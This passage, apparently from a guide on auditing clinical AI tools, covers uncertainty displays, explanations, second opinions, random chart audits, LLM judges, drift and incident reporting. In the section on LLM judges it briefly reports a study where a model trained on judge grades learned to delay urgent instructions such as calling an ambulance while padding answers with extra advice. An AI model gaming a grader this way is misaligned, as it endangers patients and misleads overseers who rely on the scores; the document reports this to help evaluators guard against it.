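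The developers did not measure whether the display reduces errors. An oncologist and a data-mining researcher tried it on two patients, and other clinicians gave feedback. Marai and colleagues don't report any figures on errors either. They had considered plain text warnings, which they compare to the ineffective disclaimers on AI search summaries, and stronger markers, which hid the prediction. To test whether the icon and the second number work, researchers would need to show clinicians predictions known to be wrong, with and without these cues, and count how many the clinicians accept.

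### Reading the stated uncertainty

The 89% forecast came with high confidence, so it matters how a tool calculates its confidence. DITTO runs each prediction at least 20 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and shows a narrow range if the answers hardly differ. A wide range is a useful warning that the prediction is unstable, but a narrow range shows only that the runs agree. A network that has learned from too few patients of the relevant kind can give the same wrong answer on every run.

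Other tools give a confidence percentage with each output. If these percentages are accurate, about nine in ten outputs marked "90% confident" will be right. A clinician can't check this on one patient, but a hospital can in a silent trial, by grouping the outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies on whether showing an AI's certainty helps clinicians. In one, seeing the certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because they stopped questioning it. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI was unsure but didn't help non-experts. In Rainey and colleagues' study, 94 radiographers and students saw a heat map for each image and then the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. This feedback improved their accuracy in general,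 but not when the AI was wrong. The evidence is thin, but it suggests slowing down when the AI reports low confidence and still doing the other checks when it reports high confidence.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, describes an attempt to restore physicians' scrutiny of AI recommendations by showing them information about the model's accuracy and confidence. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, as in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues. One group also received a two-part prompt. According to the trial's registration, it consisted of an anchor based on the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

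The accuracy figure describes the tool overall, while the colour could help a physician decide which recommendation to question. Because the same group received both, the trial can't show how much each contributes. Researchers who plant errors know which answers are wrong, but a hospital copying the design would have to base the colours on an estimate. That estimate is often the tool's own, so a wrong answer given with high confidence would be marked green.

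### Reading the explanation

A clinician who has an explanation of an AI's output can at least try to use it to catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an influential early study that gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was about 73% without AI and 61.7% with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding heat maps, which might have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the X-ray, raised accuracy to only about 64%, and that increase could have been due to chance.

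Later results are mixed. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted or understood the AI less when it explained wrong advice, which is a better response.

The variation may come partly from what the explanation allows a clinician to do. A survey by Fok and Weld, cited in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations mostly don't help people and AI do better together than either would alone, unless they help the person verify the answer.

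Suppose a tool reports a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. A heat map over the upper left chest shows the radiologist where to look, but it could look the same if the tool had mistaken a fold of skin for the edge of the lung. If the tool traces the line it took for the edge, she can check whether the line is there and whether the lung's markings continue beyond it. If they do, the lung probably hasn't collapsed at that spot.

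Solomon and colleagues designed a display for this kind of comparison. It shows the AI's diagnosis with four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of that diagnosis, and the user judges whether the patient's image resembles those four. The researchers tested the display with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician read 12 X-rays, three in each of the four formats in the table. The researchers picked images so that the AI was right on two thirds of them. The last column combines the two before it in that proportion.

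| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis with confirmed examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| AI diagnosis with a heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 70% with the examples, but that figure covers only images the AI got right. On those images, physicians were five percentage points more accurate with the examples than with the diagnosis alone, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true difference could be zero. On images the AI got wrong, the format made hardly any difference, so there is no sign that the examples helped physicians catch its errors.

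There is also no strong evidence that the wrong advice did harm, but the physicians got only 24% of these difficult images right without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The display may fail to expose errors because every example supports the AI's diagnosis. If the patient has an enlarged heart and the AI reports fluid around the lung, the physician sees four images of fluid and none of an enlarged heart. Adding examples of the second most likely diagnosis would let her compare the two and might help her catch more errors. Until a tool offers that, she can look up a few images of the other diagnosis herself.

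Explanations can also reveal a fault in the model. DITTO lists how much each feature of the patient contributed to a recommendation. For a Black patient, the list showed that race had raised the recommendation for chemotherapy during radiation by 33 percentage points. When the users changed only the patient's race to white, the model switched to recommending against it, at 73%. This version of the model imitates past physicians. Another version, which selects the treatment with the best predicted outcome, gave race a weight of less than 1%.

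Here the explanation led users to something they could test, and they did. Such an explanation helps only users who are willing to question it, and the developers warn that someone who trusts the system too much might instead take the list as a justification for treating Black patients differently.

Explanations may also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested the AICare system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which factors matter most, and users can open the data behind each factor. The clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose significantly, but their accuracy stayed about the same as without the system. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest change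 in accuracy. The senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively and used it to challenge the AI's reasoning, which is probably the best way to use such a display.

### Ordering an independent test

When a suitable test exists, it usually provides stronger evidence than anything the tool displays. Most tests are less conclusive than a biopsy can be, but the clinician can work out how much a result changes the probability.

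At Michigan, the second Epic sepsis model flagged 188 of every 1,000 patients, and 25 of them had sepsis. Suppose a further test is positive in 80% of patients with sepsis and negative in 80% of those without it. Among the 188 flagged patients, it would be positive in 20 with sepsis and about 33 without. A positive result would raise the probability of sepsis from 13% to 38%. A negative result would lower it to about 4%, but five patients with sepsis would test negative.

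The calculation assumes that the test adds new information. If the score already uses the white cell count, a clinician who treats a high count as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. A test that depends on someone's judgement, such as an ultrasound, is also more independent if that person doesn't know the AI's conclusion, which could influence their own.

If clinicians order tests only for patients the tool flags, those tests can't reveal which patients it missed. When the tool hasn't flagged a patient with worrying symptoms, the clinician can order the test she would have ordered without the tool.

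No test can confirm in advance how a patient will do over five years on a treatment, but some treatment predictions include an early part that an oncologist can check. DITTO predicts how a tumour will respond to a first course of chemotherapy as well as how long the patient will live. If the tool predicted that the tumour would shrink and a scan after that course shows that it has grown, the oncologist has a reason to doubt the later forecasts. She can also enter the actual response and run the tool again before choosing the next treatment.

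### Asking a second reader or model

A clinician may ask another AI model the same question and feel reassured if it agrees. Agreement should reassure her less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (10% of 10%). If the second model shares 60% of the first model's errors, both are wrong in 6% of cases. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases.

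| | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only the first model wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second model wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model exposes 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes, and when the two agree, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 10% to about 1%. If they share errors, the second model exposes only 40 mistakes, and agreement lowers the chance only to 6.5%. Models that share errors also agree more often, in 92% of cases rather than 82%, so a hospital that chose its second model for its agreement with the first could end up with the less useful pair.

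Models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same data, if their developers used the same faulty labels, or if they receive the same wrong input. DITTO's two predictions come from different methods, but both draw on the same few hundred patients from one hospital, and the simpler method uses the deep model's internal summaries to judge which patients are similar. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a model from another hospital would be. A hospital can measure the overlap by running both models on cases with known answers and counting how many of the first model's errors the second repeats.

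Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different diagnoses to different physicians who entered the same case. A clinician who gets a different answer on the second run learns that the first was unstable, but she learns little if the answer is the same, because most of what could have misled the model the first time is still there.

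A human colleague may make different mistakes from a model, and can examine the patient or notice that the question is the wrong one. But colleagues who have both seen the AI's output can share its errors. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, the median reader working without the AI missed 29% of the tumours that the AI would miss. With the AI, the median reader missed 61% of them. If two such readers made their errors independently, both would miss about 8% of these tumours without the AI and 37% with it. The true figures would probably be higher, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.

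It is better to ask a colleague for her opinion before showing her the output, and to give her the scan and the history without anyone else's conclusion. The same applies to a second model. If the two opinions differ, a third model trained on the same data won't add much, and the clinician will usually learn more from an independent test or from someone who has seen neither answer.

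## Measuring errors while the tool is in use

A clinician who checks individual outputs may catch some errors, but she won't learn how many the tool makes. Her department can estimate this by regularly checking a sample of outputs against a reference standard. Unlike in a silent trial, staff can see the outputs and act on them, so the department can also measure how many errors staff catch.

### A random audit that includes unflagged patients

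Suppose a tool assesses 10,000 patients in a year and flags 200 of them. The department checks all 200 and finds that 120 have the condition. To estimate how many cases the tool missed, the department also has to check among the 9,800 patients without a flag. Reading all their charts would take more than 1,600 hours at ten minutes each, so reviewers read a random 490, or one in twenty. Five of the 490 have the condition, which implies that the tool missed about 100 cases among the 9,800.

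| | Condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all checked) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged (estimated from 490) | about 100 | about 9,700 | 9,800 |

The tool therefore caught about 120 of 220 cases, a sensitivity of 55%. If the department had checked only the flagged patients, verification bias would have made the sensitivity look like 100%.

This estimate is imprecise, even with 490 charts reviewed, because it depends on only five missed cases. With three missed cases in the sample, the estimate would have been 67%, and with seven it would have been 46%. The 95% confidence interval for five in 490 is about 0.33% to 2.4%, which corresponds to between 33 and 232 missed cases in all, and a sensitivity from 79% down to 34%. If the reviewers read four times as many charts and found 20 missed cases, the interval for sensitivity would still be about 44% to 66%.

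The audit is still useful. If the maker claims a sensitivity of 85%, the department now has good evidence that the tool does worse there. If the audit had found no missed cases, the department would still have learned that, by the rule of three, there could be up to about 60 among the 9,800, so the sensitivity could be as low as 67%.

Published tests can have the same problem. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a test on 346 randomly selected chest X-rays from an emergency department. Four showed a collapsed lung, and the AI found three of them. Its sensitivity was therefore 75%, with a confidence interval of 19% to 99%. The review also reports that 99.7% of the patients the AI cleared did not have a collapsed lung, but even a program that cleared everyone would have scored 98.8%.

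Reviewers have to choose the unflagged patients at random. If they pick those with the highest scores, or those a colleague was worried about, they will find more missed cases but can't multiply the result by 20. A targeted sample is useful for learning what kinds of patient the tool misses, but the department should count it separately. The random sample takes about 82 hours, or seven hours a month over a year.

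### Cases with known answers

An audit can count the tool's errors without showing how many the staff would notice. To measure that, a department can add cases with known answers to the ordinary workload. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using machines that sometimes insert the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag.

Suppose a radiology department collects 50 old scans on which the tool missed a tumour that a biopsy later confirmed. Over a year, it adds them one at a time to the reading list, under invented names and with the tool's original output. The radiologists report the tumour on 20 of them, so they catch about 40% of this kind of error (confidence interval 28% to 54%).

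This is an estimate of d, the probability of noticing an error, which can't be estimated from a record of past use. If the same radiologists noticed four tumours that the tool had missed on that year's real scans, the tool probably missed about ten in total.

The department should keep the test cases rare, because staff who see one every day will become more watchful than usual. It should tell staff that the scheme exists, and it has to remove each case before anyone tries to call in the invented patient. The method suits scans and generated text better than bedside alerts, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert for an invented patient will try to find that patient.

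### Linking outputs to later outcomes

If a later event shows whether an output was right, a computer can do much of the checking. The department stores each output with its date and the tool's version, then matches it with pathology reports, cancer registrations, admissions or deaths. It has to wait long enough for the disease in question to show up in those records. In the UK test of Google's mammography system, most of the missed cancers were found only in the three years after screening.

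The result also depends on what the department counts as a miss. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, researchers ran a Siemens tool on all 990 first scans in a lung screening programme for Swedish women at high risk. By the study's classification, the tool missed or underrated 29 scans, and its sensitivity was 86%. But all 29 scans counted as negative under newer criteria, and the tool did not miss or underrate any of the lung cancers that doctors treated during the study, though more cancers could still appear later. A hospital would therefore have recorded 29 errors if it compared the tool only with radiologists' readings, but none if it compared the tool only with treated cancers.

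Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, linked scores to outcomes on a much larger scale. They studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. They recalculated it for about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked who had been hospitalized or died by the following March. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, that share fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores.

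The positive predictive value can fall even when the algorithm is as good as before at picking out high-risk patients, although the paper describes the fall as drift in the algorithm's performance. The score ranks veterans against each other, so about 10% of them are always in the top tenth, however healthy they all are. But the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. If the sensitivity and the false alarm rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, this drop alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 15%. The sensitivity did stay close to 48%. A hospital that sees its positive predictive value fall should check whether the condition has become rarer before it concludes that the tool has got worse.

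### Reviewers who have not seen the output

If no later event will reveal the correct answer, clinicians have to review the case. They should do so without seeing the tool's output, which could influence their reading.

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on disagreements. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools each read 3,902 brain scans for bleeding. All five called 3,517 scans negative. The researchers re-examined only the other 385 and confirmed bleeding on 176, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one AI tool had found.

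This is an efficient way to find errors that only some readers make. But if all five missed a bleed, it is among the 3,517 scans that nobody re-examined. The department can check for such misses by adding a random sample of the scans that all five read as negative. If an expert rechecked 300 of these and found no bleeding, the upper bound on the share with a missed bleed would be 1%, or about 35 scans.

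### An independent panel at Penda Health

Reviewers have to see the output when it is the text they are judging. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic group that uses AI Consult, had the tool's outputs reviewed in another way. In the version it used in 2024, a clinician could click a button to send her notes to GPT-4o and get advice on the diagnosis and treatment. Between July and September, clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

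*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the review. The team advertised for Kenyan physicians and chose 30 of the 162 who applied. These reviewers attended a half-day workshop, then scored 30 practice records that four physicians had already scored and discussed. To continue, they had to give answers close enough to the agreed ones, and all 30 passed. The reviewers then reviewed a random sample of 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed advice. At least one reviewer read each record, and a second reviewer read a random tenth without seeing the first one's scores.

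| Finding | Consultations | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| The AI response contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| The AI gave potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final record | 67 | 4.6% |
| AI advice fully or partly reduced a risk in the first notes | 118 | 8.0% |

The most common kind of harmful advice was an unsuitable drug (54 cases), followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis (37). Penda's quality team reviewed the patients' outcomes and found no resulting harm.

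These figures do not give a reliable estimate of d. Clinicians did not follow the harmful advice in 48 of the 115 cases (42%). But they changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of all the consultations, so in many of those 48 cases they may have ignored the advice without noticing that it was wrong.

Agweyu and colleagues also report that 58% of the harmful advice ended up in the record, while the tool reduced the risk in only 22% of the notes that needed it. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that some errors stay in the record if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice works only if she changes something. When the team rechecked the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician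 had already written down.

The review also depended on individual judgement. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. A department with a smaller panel should have two people rate more of the cases, at least those that either considers serious.

In a later trial at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians with and without a newer version of the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The trial included more than 9,000 patients, too few to detect a difference in rare harms. The review of 1,469 records had been enough to estimate the rate of harmful advice to within about two percentage points. Counting errors by reading outputs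 therefore requires far fewer cases than tracking patients' outcomes, although only outcomes can show whether the errors hurt anyone.

A panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the newer tool's most serious alerts and rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda can judge from this how far clinicians can rely on an alert, but not how often the tool failed to raise one when it should have.

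### LLMs as judges

Thirty physicians can review 1,469 records, but not every note from a heavily used AI scribe. Some developers and hospitals therefore have an LLM grade the notes against written criteria. They need clinicians' ratings to interpret these grades.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians rate the same sample of notes as the LLM judge, using the same criteria and without seeing its grades or each other's. The team can adjust the judge on one set of rated notes, then test it on another without changing its instructions again. In one audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

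As with automated fact-checkers, high overall agreement can hide missed errors, so the team has to measure what share of unsafe notes the judge catches and what share of safe notes it wrongly flags. The team can then use those two rates to correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge flags 800 of 10,000 notes, and that among the notes clinicians rated, it caught 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones. If r is the true share of unsafe notes, then 0.60r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.08, so r is about 5.5%. The judge has caught about 327 of 545 unsafe notes, and the other 473 flags are false alarms. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge really flags 7% of safe notes, r drops to 1.9%.

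The judge can send notes to a clinician when its confidence is low, but it won't send notes with errors it doesn't detect. Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of the notes it passes, for the same reason they check unflagged patients.

Abou Mrad and colleagues' paper warns mainly about using a judge's grades to change the system. Suppose one version of a scribe leaves out follow-up instructions in 5% of notes, and another does so in 10% but writes more neatly. A judge whose criteria don't cover follow-up will give the second version better grades. The team switches to that version, the average grade goes up, and twice as many patients have notes without their instructions. This can happen without retraining, just because the team keeps whichever version scores best.

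Training a model on a judge's grades can have the same effect. In one study of medical consultations, a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate, as judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in the training. The study did not measure harm to patients, and some of the other evidence on the problem comes from preprints.

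Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the changed system with the old one on cases that played no part in choosing the change. The assessors should not know which system produced which text or what grades the judge gave. This protects the test from the judge's errors, but only as long as the team doesn't use the cases to revise the scribe. If the team keeps revising the scribe until it does well on them, the team needs new cases.

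### Monitoring without reference answers

Reference answers are expensive and often late, so many hospitals also watch for changes they can detect without them. Software can compare this month's patients with last year's, or track how many patients the tool flags. It can also run a second model alongside the tool and record how often the two disagree.

These signals can reveal some faults within days. If the share of patients without a blood count jumps from 5% to 40%, or the number of alerts halves overnight, something has probably gone wrong with the data. But unusual inputs don't always lead to wrong outputs. A clinic that starts seeing older patients will trigger a warning even if the tool works well for them.

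The more serious problem is a change that these signals miss. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the patients' characteristics, such as their age or blood results. Concept drift is a change in the relation between those characteristics and the condition the tool predicts.

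Suppose a tool predicts whether a common antibiotic will cure a urinary infection, using the patient's age, symptoms and urine test. It was trained on patients, 85% of whom recovered. Then local bacteria become resistant, and only 65% recover. The patients look the same as before, so the tool still predicts that 85% will recover, and neither its inputs nor its outputs change. A second model trained on patients from the same years makes the same mistake, so the two models still agree. Only the patients' recovery, or a laboratory test of the bacteria, can show that the predictions are now wrong.

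Even when the inputs do change, the change may not explain a loss of accuracy. Kolla and colleagues found large shifts in 19 inputs to the veterans' score, including office visits, telehealth and hospital stays. Most of these shifts happened during the pandemic. Retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the drift. A shift in inputs is a good reason to start an audit sooner, but monitoring inputs can't replace an audit.

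### Drift and software updates

A single audit covers only one period, so a department has to repeat it. But small monthly samples are noisy. Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs a month and expect two errors. By chance, they would find four or more in about one month in seven, so a month with four errors is no reason for alarm.

A cumulative chart makes better use of the data by adding up each month's difference between the errors found and the errors expected. If reviewers expect two errors a month but find four, three, four and three, the surplus grows to six. When eight errors are expected, 14 or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The department can investigate when the surplus reaches a limit set in advance. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose similar charts to track disagreements between clinicians and an LLM judge.

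A software update can suddenly change a tool's accuracy. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis which found that 44.9% of the AI devices for radiology authorised in the US had received software updates. If reviewers have checked 600 outputs of the old version and found no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.5%. The department can't assume that this bound holds for the new version. If it checks 60 outputs of the new version and finds no errors, those outputs alone give an upper bound of 5%.

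The earlier evidence still has some value, since most updates change only part of a program. To find out how much still applies, the department can run both versions on a stored set of cases with known answers. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and the two versions differ on 40 of 500 cases. On the other 460 they are right or wrong together, so the comparison depends only on the 40. If the new version is right on 25 of them and the old one on 15, the new one looks slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

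Stored cases can't show how the new version handles patients or equipment that the hospital didn't have when it collected the cases, so reviewers should also check some fresh outputs. They should do the same when the hospital itself changes something, such as a scanner or a clinical note template. The department can only check an update it knows about, so each stored output should carry a version number.

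### Why few incident reports do not show few errors

Incident reports are a poor substitute for this work. In the US, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices and linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to them. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, so nearly all of the devices had few reports or none.

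A device with few reports may still make errors often, because someone has to notice an error before anyone can report it, and a doctor who finds a tool unhelpful may stop looking at it. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate. A device may even have many reports because its manufacturer is unusually conscientious.

A system that collects reports about individual patients will miss some errors. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The tool is badly wrong, but no single patient's result can prove it.

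The existing reports are often hard to use. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional. The only two reports classified as deaths concerned people who had used a blood glucose monitor, and neither report suggested that the device was responsible.

Reports of problems with a device are worth taking seriously, but their absence is weak evidence of safety. Recalls offer a rough test of this. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices authorised in the US. They found nothing for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 826. The researchers matched records by name, so they may have missed some. Of the 16 devices that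 appeared in both MAUDE and the European notices, 8 had been recalled.

Recalls don't capture every fault either. TechTarget describes a study that found 182 recalls of AI devices, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the study did not count software updates unless they were labelled as recalls, so it would have missed a fault that a manufacturer fixed in a routine update.

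A large number of reports can mislead too. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received eight reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed and don't show that the AI was at fault. More surgeons may have been using the system, or surgeons may have been more inclined to report problems. The increase is still a good reason to investigate.

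To make a hospital's own reports more useful, Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest recording the tool's version, the state of the input data, the output, what the clinician did in response, and what happened to the patient. They also suggest recording how many times staff used the tool, where the hospital can count this, so that it can calculate a rate.

### Returning the results to clinicians

A department that has measured a tool's errors still has to report them to the people who use the tool. A single accuracy figure doesn't help them much, because they can't tell from it which outputs to doubt.

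*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* sorts a tool's errors on chest and abdominal CT scans by how much they mattered. Of the 377 errors, 266 were minor, such as overlooking a tiny harmless cyst, and only 20 were major. All 20 were missed findings, eight of them in the liver. A radiologist who knows this can check the liver carefully herself, whereas one who hears only the total may stop trusting the tool altogether.

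It also helps to know which errors people fail to correct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. A screening unit with similar results should focus its next teaching session on masses.

For the tool that flagged 200 of 10,000 patients, the department might send its staff this message:

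> Last year the tool flagged 200 patients, and 120 of them had the condition. It probably missed about 100 others, but the number could be anywhere from 33 to 232. Three of the five missed patients we found had no blood count when the tool calculated their score. Please don't treat a low score as reassuring if the blood count is missing.

The message gives numbers of patients, states the uncertainty and describes what staff should do differently. It also includes the correct flags, because clinicians who see only the errors may lose trust in a tool that is still useful.

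Individual cases make the message easier to remember, and a clinician learns more from one of her own patients if she hears about the case within days. But cases alone may not correct a mistaken impression of the tool. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every patient's outcome, one after another, and still overestimated how well the drug worked in the patients the AI favoured. Staff should therefore also see the totals for flagged and unflagged patients side by side.

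The department can then check whether the feedback worked by repeating the test with known answers, using new cases of similar difficulty. If its radiologists reported 20 of the 50 hidden tumours before the feedback and 35 of 50 afterwards, they are probably catching more of the tool's errors. If the number hardly changes, the department should try a different approach, such as having a second radiologist read the kinds of scan where the tool most often misses tumours.

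## When an output cannot be checked, and who is responsible

An audit can tell a doctor how often a tool is wrong, but she still has to decide what to do with the output in front of her. Four questions can help:

1. Is there a check that could show this output to be wrong?
2. Can she do it before she has to act?
3. If she acts on a wrong output, will anyone find out in time to put it right?
4. How much harm would she do by following a wrong output, and how much by ignoring a correct one?

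If a clinician can check the output in time, she should, and the check should be more thorough when the possible harm is greater. *Balancing Innovation and Control* similarly proposes guidelines that match the amount of human oversight to the potential harm. If she can't check the output, it matters more whether an error would be discovered later, because the risk of an error that will come to light tomorrow is easier to accept than the risk of one nobody would ever discover.

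The table applies the questions to three outputs.

| | Draft letter | Sepsis alert | Survival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a check? | Yes, the chart | Partly, an examination and blood tests | Only of its inputs |
| Can she do it before acting? | Yes, in minutes | Some of it | No |
| Would an error show later? | Sometimes | Often not, because treatment can hide it | Hardly ever |
| Harm of following a wrong output | Wrong drug or missed follow-up | Unneeded antibiotics | Loss of a treatment that would have helped |
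| Harm of ignoring a correct output | More time spent writing | Later treatment | Side effects with no benefit |

### A draft letter

Suppose a tool drafts a letter referring a patient to a cardiologist. Before the doctor signs it, she can compare the letter's diagnoses, drugs and requests with the chart. If she has no time for that, she can write a three-line letter herself. She shouldn't count on the cardiologist to find a mistake, because he will probably assume she has read the letter.

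A clinician also has to make sure that her corrections reach the final version. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, in the newsletter rationals, describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 after a hospital visit for tonsillitis. An AI tool called Annie had summarised the visit as likely angina in a man with type 2 diabetes, and had invented a list of drugs and a hospital. The NHS said that a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but, while distracted, saved the original instead of the corrected version. The error came to light because a nurse questioned the entry at a blood test the day after the invitation arrived. A missing allergy would not have led to an unexpected invitation, so it might have gone unnoticed.

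### A sepsis alert

A doctor can't check a sepsis score against a source, but she can examine the patient at once and order blood tests. A blood culture may take a day or more, so if the patient looks very ill, the doctor might start antibiotics immediately and stop them if the results point to something else. If the patient looks well, the doctor might repeat the measurements an hour later.

Whether an alert justifies a response depends on how much time the response takes and how much harm it could do. In the Michigan figures for the second Epic model, 25 of 188 flagged patients had sepsis, or about 6.5 false alarms for each correct one. If a bedside assessment takes five minutes, staff would spend about 38 minutes for each flagged patient who had sepsis, which seems worthwhile. Giving antibiotics to all 188 would make sense only if the benefit of treating one septic patient early outweighed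 the harm of 6.5 unneeded courses. A doctor can therefore reasonably examine every flagged patient and treat only some of them.

### A survival prediction

Suppose a tool predicts that a man with throat cancer will live as long with radiotherapy alone as with radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Leaving out the chemotherapy would spare him its side effects. His oncologist can confirm that the tool has the right tumour stage and smoking history, but no test can show her in advance whether the prediction is right, and how he fares afterwards won't show it either.

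Because the possible harm is large and permanent, the forecast alone shouldn't change the patient's treatment. Unless someone has shown that patients do at least as well when oncologists follow the tool, his oncologist should recommend what she would have recommended without it. She can still discuss his case with other specialists because of the forecast, and they may find a separate reason to leave out the chemotherapy, such as poor kidney function.

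### Choices when no check is available

If a doctor can't check an output before she acts, she can rely on the tool's measured performance, wait for a confirming test before taking a risky step, limit what she uses the output for, or disregard it.

A clinician can reasonably rely on measured performance if the hospital has tested the current version of the tool on patients like hers and the error rate is acceptable for the decision. Missing 5% of tumours might be acceptable if the tool only sets the order in which a radiologist reads the scans, but not if it decides which scans go unread.

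Waiting for a test makes most sense when the output suggests an action that is hard to undo. A surgeon can wait for a biopsy before removing a breast, even if she is fairly sure the AI's mark on the mammogram is right.

Doctors can also let a tool change their judgment in only one direction. For example, a doctor might let a high risk score raise her concern but never let a low score reduce it. A wrong low score then does little harm, because she would have treated that patient the same way without the tool. The drawback is that the tool can only add to her work.

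Setting the output aside is the best choice if the patient is outside the tool's intended use, its inputs are wrong, or nobody can produce a relevant test of it. It's better for the clinician to decide this before looking at the output, because a number is hard to forget.

### The harm of rejecting correct outputs

Ignoring a tool can also hurt patients, even though it may feel cautious. A nurse who dismissed all 188 of those sepsis alerts would be right 163 times and might conclude that ignoring them was sensible, but she would also have dismissed the alerts for 25 patients who had sepsis.

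A reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews every answer and reverses half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She corrects 25 errors but introduces about 48, so the total rises from 50 to about 73. To reduce the total, she would have to reverse fewer than 2.6% of the correct answers. But some errors do more harm than others, so her review may still have been worthwhile if the 25 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 48 new ones led only to extra scans.

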